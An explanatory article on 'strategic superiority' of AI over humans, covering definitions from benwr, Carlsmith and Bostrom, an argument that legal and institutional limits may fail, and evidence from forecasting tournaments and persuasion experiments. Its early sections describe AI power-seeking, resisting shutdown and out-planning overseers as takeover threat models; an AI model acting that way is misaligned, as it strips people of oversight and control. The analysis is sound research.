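# Strategic superiority of advanced AI over humans and what it implies for governance

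## What it means for AI to be strategically better than people

Strategic superiority over humans is the hypothesis that AI systems will become better than the most capable people and organisations at forming plans and carrying them out in the real world. This is narrower than the idea that AI will be smarter than people, because a system could solve problems no mathematician can solve and still fail to run a company, win an election or outlast a rival in a price war. The hypothesis matters for law and government because both depend on people being able to watch, understand and, where necessary, stop those they govern. All of this would be harder with an AI system that regularly out-planned its overseers.

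The idea of a machine that makes strategic decisions is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a study of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), recounts a 1943 lunch at Bell Labs between the mathematician Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Turing said he wanted to build only a mediocre brain, not a powerful one, something like the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. It would take in facts about commodity prices and stocks and then answer whether to buy or sell. The paper calls this an "AI CEO" and notes that it has not yet been realised. Turing's machine would do only part of a chief executive's job, since someone else would still have to find the money, place the order and deal with the competitors.

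### Analysis and strategy

Knowledge-intensive tasks differ from strategic action. The result of a knowledge-intensive task, such as analysis, forecasting, legal drafting or negotiation, depends mainly on gathering, weighing and applying information. Strategic action is choosing and carrying out a course of action over time, under uncertainty, among others who respond to it. People confuse the two partly because strategic action often includes knowledge-intensive tasks.

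A hypothetical firm is deciding whether to enter a market that one incumbent dominates. It would gain 10 million dollars if the incumbent holds its prices and lose 6 million if the incumbent cuts them. If p is the probability of a price cut, entry is worth 10(1 − p) − 6p, or 10 − 16p, million dollars on average, so the firm should enter only if p is below 0.625. An analyst studies the incumbent's costs and past behaviour, estimates p at 0.7, reports an expected loss of 1.2 million dollars and advises against entry, which is right given that estimate.

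A strategist looks for ways to change the 0.7 probability of a price cut. Suppose the firm first spends 1 million signing large customers to long contracts. A price cut would then win the incumbent very little, so p might fall to 0.4, which would make entry worth 2.6 million after the cost of the contracts. Even with a more accurate estimate of p, someone would still have to sign those customers before the incumbent hears of it, keep the lender patient, and decide whether to fight on or sell after the incumbent buys the firm's main supplier in the second year.

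Csaszar and colleagues study the analyst's half of the problem, which they call strategic foresight. This is the capacity to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes accurately before they occur. They contrast it with chess and protein folding, where the objective is fixed and solutions can be checked against independent ground truth. Strategic decisions are made with incomplete information, in an environment that changes partly because of what the players do. In their test, language models and human managers ranked thirty technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so it measured judgement but not the ability to run a project. Experience of execution can even harm foresight, as in 2021 work they cite by Peterson and Wu, where it made entrepreneurs worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market. Csaszar and colleagues also suggest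 that if good forecasts become a commodity, the advantage will pass to firms with better data, better framing of problems and the organisation to act on forecasts in time.

### Strategically superhuman agents

The term "strategically superhuman" comes from a forum user, benwr, in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong from early 2025. benwr's starting question is when humanity should count as having "lost the game" to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step. The usual milestones help little, on this view, because people designed them to be neutral about which capabilities matter. benwr proposes to watch for agents that are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The people who have this ability now tend to be world-class chief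 executives, military officers and statesmen. It is a loose family of skills that depends on circumstances, and in the present world it includes at least these:

- modelling and predicting the world across some broad domain, and above all predicting individual people and groups;
- social skill, which takes in persuasion, manipulation, delegation and the building of coalitions;
- robust planning and the gathering of resources on a scale of years, with the ability to change the plan as the situation changes.

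In the market example, the firm uses modelling to estimate p, social skill to get contracts signed, and planning to stay solvent into the second year.

The definition is appealing partly because it leaves out abilities that don't affect how dangerous an agent is. An agent that is bad at solving a Rubik's cube by hand, for example, can pay or persuade a person to do it. benwr also allows that an AI system that rapidly improved its own design might still fall short as a strategist, since it would have to learn about people almost entirely without dealing with them in real time, though he finds this implausible. benwr concedes that the concept is as vague as its competitors and claims only that it is closer to the core of the problem.

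The definition also takes resources into account. A commenter, who had also written *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, asked whether humanity would have lost if someone ran a small agent on a laptop with little money and no safeguards, and the agent achieved little. benwr replied that such an agent does not meet the definition, because it cannot act on the scale of the most strategically capable human groups, however well it reasons. Under this definition, an AI system inside a sealed simulation that cannot affect the outside world has no strategic power. The commenter still doubted that even the best human groups are very powerful without large resources, but granted that a system with better-than-human strategy and 10 billion dollars could do "a fair bit of damage".

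The more resources a system must have to count as "strategically superhuman", the closer the term comes to meaning "already powerful", and the less informative it is to say that such systems would have power. The interesting claim is that skill would let a system acquire those resources, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### Neighbouring terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed strategizing as one of six "superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes it as the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. The other five are intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. benwr's notion combines strategizing, social manipulation and the part of economic productivity that involves acquiring money. The summary measures every superpower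 against the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom applies that demanding standard only to intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, and compares a strategist with its rivals.

"Strategic awareness" is a much weaker condition than strategic superiority, though the terms sound similar. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) defines the systems that worry him by three properties. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The second, agentic planning, means using models of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. The third, strategic awareness, means that those models represent reasonably accurately the effects of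 gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, a strategically aware system could predict what would happen if it resisted shutdown or got more computing power at least as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

Even a mediocre politician has strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an agentic planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not even an agentic planner if it does not choose its output to promote some objective of its own. Because strategy is only one item on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, a system could meet all three of his conditions by being superb at hacking, even if it were no better at strategy than an ordinary manager. He deliberately includes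 more systems than benwr does. He says he errs towards including weaker systems and has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) discusses Carlsmith's condition alongside an even narrower notion, situational awareness. This means only that a system is aware that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use.

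Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), distinguishes absolute thresholds, which don't depend on what humans can do, from thresholds that are relative to humans. "Big-picture strategic awareness", which Carlsmith cites as close to his own idea, is an absolute threshold. It requires the system's model of the world to include facts such as that it runs on hardware and stops if someone switches the hardware off. Strategic superiority is relative to humans, so it can change even if the machine doesn't.

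The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, mostly refers to breadth of ability. Arbital defines it as the general ability to learn new domains that sets humans apart from chimpanzees. Others use the term more loosely, and Carlsmith glosses one common sense as "you know, the big AI thing". An AGI could be a poor strategist, as many generally intelligent people are. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Those domains would normally include strategy, so a superintelligence should have the skills on benwr's list, though it might not have the resources. A strategically superhuman agent need not be superintelligent, because it can be ordinary at most things.

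### Better than which people?

Whether an AI system counts as strategically better than people can depend on which people it is compared with. The usual human baselines are average people, experts, the best organisations, or any of these using AI tools. Csaszar and colleagues compared their models with 346 employed managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training. Beating these people at ranking ventures is a real result, but it doesn't show how the models would fare against a venture-capital firm with its own data and contacts. Carlsmith's baseline is "the best humans", although he observes in a note that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. benwr's baseline is the best groups, which seems right for questions about whether institutions can keep control, since an AI agent trying to evade a tax authority or outbid an army would face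 the whole organisation rather than its median employee.

The first commenter under benwr's post bases an objection on the fact that the best groups also have AI. If AI systems make people better strategists, the bar for "superhuman" rises with every improvement in AI, and even arbitrarily powerful systems might never cross it. If the definition instead means better than people as they are today, the conclusion is surprising, because one can easily picture worlds where unaligned and unrestricted agents are still no match for people with good AI tools.

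benwr accepted that the goalposts move. They always have: somebody invented crowdfunding, and people could suddenly coordinate in ways they could not before. The commenter pressed the point. If the bar can move, then keeping it ahead of the machines looks like the most obvious way out, and the post did not seem to consider it. benwr agreed that this was possible in principle but did not place much hope in it, because of "strategy-stealing", the idea that an actor can copy whatever works for its rival. An AI tool that strengthens a company would usually strengthen an AI agent too. The exceptions benwr named are changes to people themselves, through brain-computer interfaces or through what the reply calls "superbabies", children with enhanced abilities.

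The reply holds for software. If a tool performs most of a task, the person using it adds little. In the Kickstarter study, teams that combined human and AI judgments did no better than the best model alone, though this is limited evidence because the task was only to rank options. People also hold things that an agent cannot copy by running the same program, such as legal title, public office, the loyalty of other people and physical control of the computers. Whether these keep the human baseline ahead depends on power and institutions, and strategy-stealing does not settle it.

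### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the worry about strategic superiority takes the form of an argument:

1. AI exceeds skilled people in the component skills of strategy: modelling people and the world, social skill, and planning and gathering resources.
2. Those skills combine into better action in the open world, over years and against opponents.
3. Such action brings power that people cannot match or take back.
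4. Law and institutions work only on actors whom people can monitor, understand and sanction.
5. So existing limits will not reliably hold for such systems.

Earlier versions of the argument take bigger steps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which reconstructs the argument of Bostrom's book premise by premise, goes directly from the existence of superintelligence to the claim that some superintelligent agent will probably acquire a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. Dividing that step into smaller ones shows where a sceptic might disagree. Someone may accept that AI forecasts and persuades better than experts but doubt that these skills would achieve anything against opponents who push back for three years. Someone else may accept that AI would be a brilliant strategist but deny that this would give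 it much power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis takes roughly the second position in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questioning whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

The fourth step is about people and their institutions, and it could be false no matter how capable AI becomes. It assumes that institutions need what Tony Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. If some institutions work without that parity, they may also work for governing AI.

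The five steps do not cover the systems' goals. A strategically superhuman agent with harmless goals might never test the limits around it, so the conclusion is only that the limits do not *reliably* hold, not that they will fail. Carlsmith addresses goals in two separate premises. The first is that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive systems that would. The second is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways. In benwr's view, either the agents have goals compatible with human interests, or people must model and enforce limits on the agents' capabilities with increasing accuracy. A later commenter suggested another option from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which is agents that remain uncertain about the human objective and therefore ask permission and defer.

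The catastrophic scenario, in which people permanently lose control, requires all four premises and a further assumption about goals. Like any long argument, the case for it is fragile. If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent. When Carlsmith published his six-premise argument, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

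A weaker version of the argument is that only some particular rules stop working, and it needs only parts of premises 1 and 4. For example, a consumer-protection rule may rely on customers noticing when a seller is pressuring them. If an AI system persuades so well that customers do not notice, and the rule has no other way to catch the pressure, the rule fails. The system does not need long-term plans, money, or power that would be hard to take back. It only needs to exceed the relevant human baseline in one skill, where a rule depends on people keeping up.

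## Predicting uncertain outcomes

Forecasting is the part of strategy where the first premise is easiest to check, because anyone can score a forecast after the event. In mid-2025, AI systems were still clearly worse than the best human forecasters. By the end of 2026, they had roughly matched them on short-term questions, and in one test of business judgement they did much better than managers.

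### The venture tournament

Csaszar and colleagues tested prediction in business by having models and people rank thirty Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. Every project launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have remembered the outcome. The researchers collected the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and archived them publicly before knowing the results. The models and people worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages. The summaries left out the product's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments.

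Each of nineteen language models judged all 435 pairs of the thirty projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and named a winner, and the researchers ranked the projects by their wins. The 346 managers did the same task, but each judged only three pairs, so their answers form a single pooled ranking. The three investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. They sorted all thirty summaries on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

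The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of projects and d is the number of places by which a forecaster misplaced each project.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the money that the true top five raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% (about 344) | over 83% |
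| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% (about 291) | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% (about 244) | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% (about 226) | under 50% |

The formula implies that the best model was typically about 6 places out, the best investor 9 and the worst investor 12. For the best investor, Csaszar and colleagues report 67 per cent of pairs in their results but roughly 60 per cent, which would be 261 pairs, in their introduction and discussion. The higher figure fits a correlation of 0.45 better and makes the gap between model and investor noticeably smaller.

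The gap between the best model and the pooled managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). The gap between the best model and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and luck may have raised the 0.74 because it is the highest score among nineteen models. A second round, which tested only models on 26 new projects, eases this concern. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 about 0.69, on projects that were harder to tell apart.

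The managers' ranking as a whole was hardly better than chance, yet the last column of the table shows that their top five projects would have captured 85 per cent of the available money, about as much as the good models' picks. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78 per cent of what the true top five raised, so anyone who picked those two did well, however badly they ranked the rest. An investor who cares mainly about finding the few big winners would have gained little by replacing the crowd of managers with a model.

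The human baseline was also low. Thirteen of the thirty projects offered a physical product, and the other seventeen offered an app, a website or other software. Based on the amounts in the paper's appendix, choosing the physical product in every mixed pair and tossing a coin for the rest would have got about 69 per cent of pairs right, slightly more than the best investor. This rule was found after the fact, but it also gets about 67 per cent right in the second sample. Most of the people did not beat it, while the best models beat it comfortably, so their predictions reflected more than the difference between physical products and software.

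Csaszar and colleagues give three reasons why a model might predict better than a person. First, it has the computing capacity to weigh many weak signals together, while a manager tends to fix on a few features of a venture. Second, it has trained on descriptions of far more products and markets than any investor meets in a career. Third, it is more consistent. People often give different answers to the same question on different days, and this noise makes them less accurate even if they are right on average.

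The tournament did not test these reasons separately, and the evidence for them is mixed. A small version of Google's Gemma model did better than one several times its size, which counts against the idea that breadth of information determines success. Scores on a test of broad academic knowledge did not predict success, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level reasoning problems, did. On consistency, the researchers ran four models ten times each and pooled the answers, but accuracy did not improve on average, so the remaining mistakes were probably ones that each model made every time.

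### The Metaculus Cup

Most managers have never practised forecasting as a skill in itself, but people who have can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a public forecasting platform. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Hundreds of entrants had predicted things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. People had taken the first two places in the spring Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

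Metaculus scores entrants against one another. On a yes-or-no question, it compares two forecasters using 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. An entrant's "peer score" is the average of this comparison over all the other entrants. In the Cup it is also averaged over the time the question stays open, so being right early raises the score. If one forecaster says 80 per cent and another says 60, the first gains about 29 points on the second when the event happens and loses about 69 when it does not. On average, the forecast of 80 per cent gains 9 points if the true chance is 80 per cent, but it loses 10 if the true chance is 60 per cent, so overconfidence lowers a forecaster's expected score.

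A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first among hundreds of entrants. The humans who enter are also not necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose own system came third in the spring.

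Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in a separate series called FutureEval. It selects ten professional forecasters to answer the same questions as the bots (automated forecasters), and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season they were compared: −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots, for example 61 per cent instead of 50. A score of −0.26 is practically a tie (p = 0.935).

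In the same summer that a bot won the Cup, a team of the best bots did not beat a team of carefully chosen professionals. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots came close to the professionals, as the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring round, according to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could pass its professionals by mid-2027, and that now looks plausible.

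The leading bots do more than pass a question to a chatbot. The bot that won the spring FutureEval tournament searches several news services at once, reads screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the forecasts from several runs. Preseen's system worked through Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a design in which the model keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. The common practice is instead to add everything the model finds to one ever longer text.

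The results of Metaculus's own, plainer bots show the difference such additions make. These bots consist of a standard model, a news search and a single prompt. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, reports that one of them came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. However, only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those. The additions do not have to be expensive. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the summer Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than 15 million dollars between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

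### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

"Superforecasters" are people with the best records over many forecasting questions. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test, and entrants may use any tools.

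The Forecasting Research Institute measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5, the best model then in the sample, scored 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 would take about fifteen months to close. The institute projected parity for late 2026, with a wide margin of error, and the systems reached it a little early.

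"Parity" here means that a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lower values are weaker support for parity, since a real but modest human lead could easily produce them. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

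*Not So Fast* is a sharp reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Its best point is that the superforecasters in the comparison gave their forecasts in 2024, largely working alone and with little chance to update, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. The institute has since used a statistical adjustment to compare those 2024 forecasts with the forecasts of systems that answer newer questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin in every round, but by spring 2026 that margin had almost gone.

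A harder problem is that AI systems can copy market prices. ForecastBench's dataset questions are about the future values of published series, such as a share price or an economic statistic. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants can see the current market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, checked 527 entrants as of 11 August and found none that reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast. If even superforecasters can barely improve on the price, an AI system can match them on these questions by repeating the price, so a tie is weak evidence about the system's own judgement.

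Copying market prices does not explain the AI systems' results on the dataset questions or their near-tie with Metaculus's professionals, whose forecasts the bots could not see. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on the dataset questions in a preliminary July table, although one would expect software to be good at looking up long data series and working out base rates. There is also some evidence from real-money betting. FutureSearch, the start-up whose system came fifth in the summer Cup, had made about 6 per cent since June on a 100,000-dollar portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, though that could be luck over so short a time.

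Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, and superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market put it in the low nineties. Under Metaculus's scoring rule, that forecast would gain them roughly 8 points, but they would have faced an unlimited loss if the Fed had held rates. A single success at 100 per cent is poor evidence of better judgement. Good Judgment also claims a long record of beating the market on such decisions, which would be good evidence.

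### From forecasts to foresight

Together, these tests support the claim that good AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters when the question is clear and the answer is known within a few months. Strategic foresight also requires predictions about vaguer questions and over longer periods.

In these tests, someone else chose the questions. A Kickstarter ranking or a Cup question comes with its options and deadline already fixed, whereas a chief executive has to notice that a supplier's finances are worth asking about. Good Judgment says it gathers its topics from decision-makers for this reason. The venture tournament also had no rivals who could react to a decision, since the Kickstarter backers did not change their behaviour in response to a model's rankings.

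Strategists also need conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one thing if another happens. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and a better test was under way.

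Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to act. The firm in the market-entry example wants to know whether signing large customers first will make a price cut less likely. Suppose firms in the past mostly signed long contracts when they already expected a price war. Price cuts would then be more common among firms that had signed contracts, even if every contract had made a cut less likely. A forecaster who learned only this pattern would wrongly advise against the contracts. The firm needs a causal forecast, which predicts what difference the contracts would make. It can rarely check such a forecast afterwards, because once it signs the contracts it never sees what would have happened without them.

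The Cup also covers only about four months, while many institutions plan over years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks that human judgement still has an edge over those longer periods, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

Some outcomes also cannot be predicted with certainty by anyone. If an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening on all the evidence available, the ideal forecast is 90 per cent, and its expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A more intelligent forecaster could not lower that score without new information, which for some events does not exist yet. Weather forecasts become useless after about fifteen days because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow quickly. Nobody knows how close the best forecasters of elections and wars already are to a similar limit.

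### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the best accuracy possible.

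The 2026 results have not refuted this. The venture tournament was about crowdfunding, and its managers had no training in forecasting. The Cup was open to anyone, and ForecastBench compares AI systems with people who made their forecasts two years earlier, mostly working alone. The FutureEval series comes closest to the right test because it compares a trained team with the best bots. The team was still slightly ahead in summer 2026. But the questions range from Tesla's deliveries to elections, so the series only partly tests the claim about geopolitics.

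Still, the prediction looks much less secure than it did in mid-2025, when the professionals led by 20 points a question. A year later they led by almost nothing. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, the bots should now stall at about the human level. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is equally consistent with a stall, slow progress or noise. "Meaningfully" is also so vague that a narrow lead for the bots would not clearly refute the prediction. A reasonable test would be whether the bots lead a professional team by about ten points a question, on geopolitical questions, for several seasons in a row. If they did, it would be hard to maintain that people had been near the limit.

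The argument from chance is also limited to cases where people already predict very well, and the Kickstarter managers did not. Most organisations make most of their decisions without a superforecaster, so an AI system that only equalled the best forecasters would still predict much better than the people it competes with.

AI forecasting would also be far cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A firm that might otherwise commission one forecast of whether its main rival will cut prices could get forecasts for every rival, under every version of its plan, and update them each morning. The quality of these forecasts would depend on how well AI systems answer conditional questions, where they are still weaker.

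## Persuading and negotiating

A strategist, unlike a forecaster, has to get other people to do things. The firm in the market-entry example needs large customers to sign long contracts before the incumbent reacts, and its salesperson could succeed in three ways. A customer might say the contract looks sensible, which is a change in stated belief, or sign it, which is a change in behaviour. The customer might also come to trust the firm, turn down the incumbent's discount a year later and bring in two other buyers, which is lasting influence.

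The firm's plan needs the signature and the trust. Researchers mostly measure stated beliefs, because that only requires asking the same question before and after a conversation. AI systems are now clearly better than highly skilled people at changing those beliefs, at least in short text conversations. They have also beaten professionals at obtaining very small donations. There is much less evidence about lasting influence, or about negotiating against skilled people.

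### Debaters and canvassers

The best evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their planned analyses before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then texted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI system, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

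The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

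| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice; prizes up to £1,000, plus a bonus for doing well relative to AI | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
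| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; a week to prepare; the same prizes | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; choice of issues; the same prizes and bonus | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average. The elite debaters outperformed ordinary people by 3.6 points, and the AI systems outperformed the debaters by more than that. Even the most persuasive individuals seem to have fallen short of the AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems in those experiments.

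To help the debaters catch up, the coaching let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable factual claims per conversation. But in a direct before-and-after comparison, their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance.

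### Speed and information

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won mainly because they delivered more information in the time available. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems began almost at once and wrote 294.

To test this explanation, the researchers slowed some of the AI persuaders down to about 92 seconds per reply and limited them to about 51 words. The models did not reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring each model's overall average in line with the debaters'. For example, if the debaters averaged 54 words and a model had averaged 60 halfway through the planned conversations, its next target would be 48. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so a small lead for either side is still possible.

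Other results fit the same explanation. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about 6 points lower on how well it understood them. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

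The number of claims probably does not fully explain persuasiveness, though. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54 per cent increase, coaching raised the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made 12, more than twice as many, and only tied with them. On the logarithmic scale, going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about 4 points, so its lead over the coached debaters should have gained it more than 3. The tie suggests that the debaters did something else better, such as choosing the claim that mattered most to the person they were talking to.

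The experiment's rules also increased the AI's speed advantage. To keep AI-generated text out of the human replies, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for an answer. A real campaigner can paste in a paragraph prepared earlier or one a chatbot has just written. The experiment therefore shows that AI beats experts working unaided, but not that it beats experts with AI tools. But nobody has to slow an AI system down outside an experiment, so it makes sense to count its speed as a real advantage.

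In earlier work, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also took part in these experiments, found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI does not conclude that falsehoods persuade better than facts. One possible explanation it mentions is that a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

### Donations and lasting effects

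The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence compared with the control group (11.3 to 23.1), and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). The claim that AI was "nearly 3x more effective" comes from these results.

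That ratio is much less certain than it sounds, because the canvassers' interval reaches down to zero, and dividing by a number that might be near zero can give almost any answer. The difference between the two, 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1), is more certain. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated also gave more. The researchers had told the model to use only one approach, explaining what each donation achieves, but participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on six others, including emotional appeal and helping them plan how to give.

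In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was an AI or a human. Participants from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 to divide, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. This follow-up was not preregistered, but it is the best available evidence on whether a single conversation has a lasting influence.

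Results from shorter follow-ups look somewhat better for AI. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments in which chatbots argued for election candidates. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, said that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. He called it comparatively rare for any effect to last that long.

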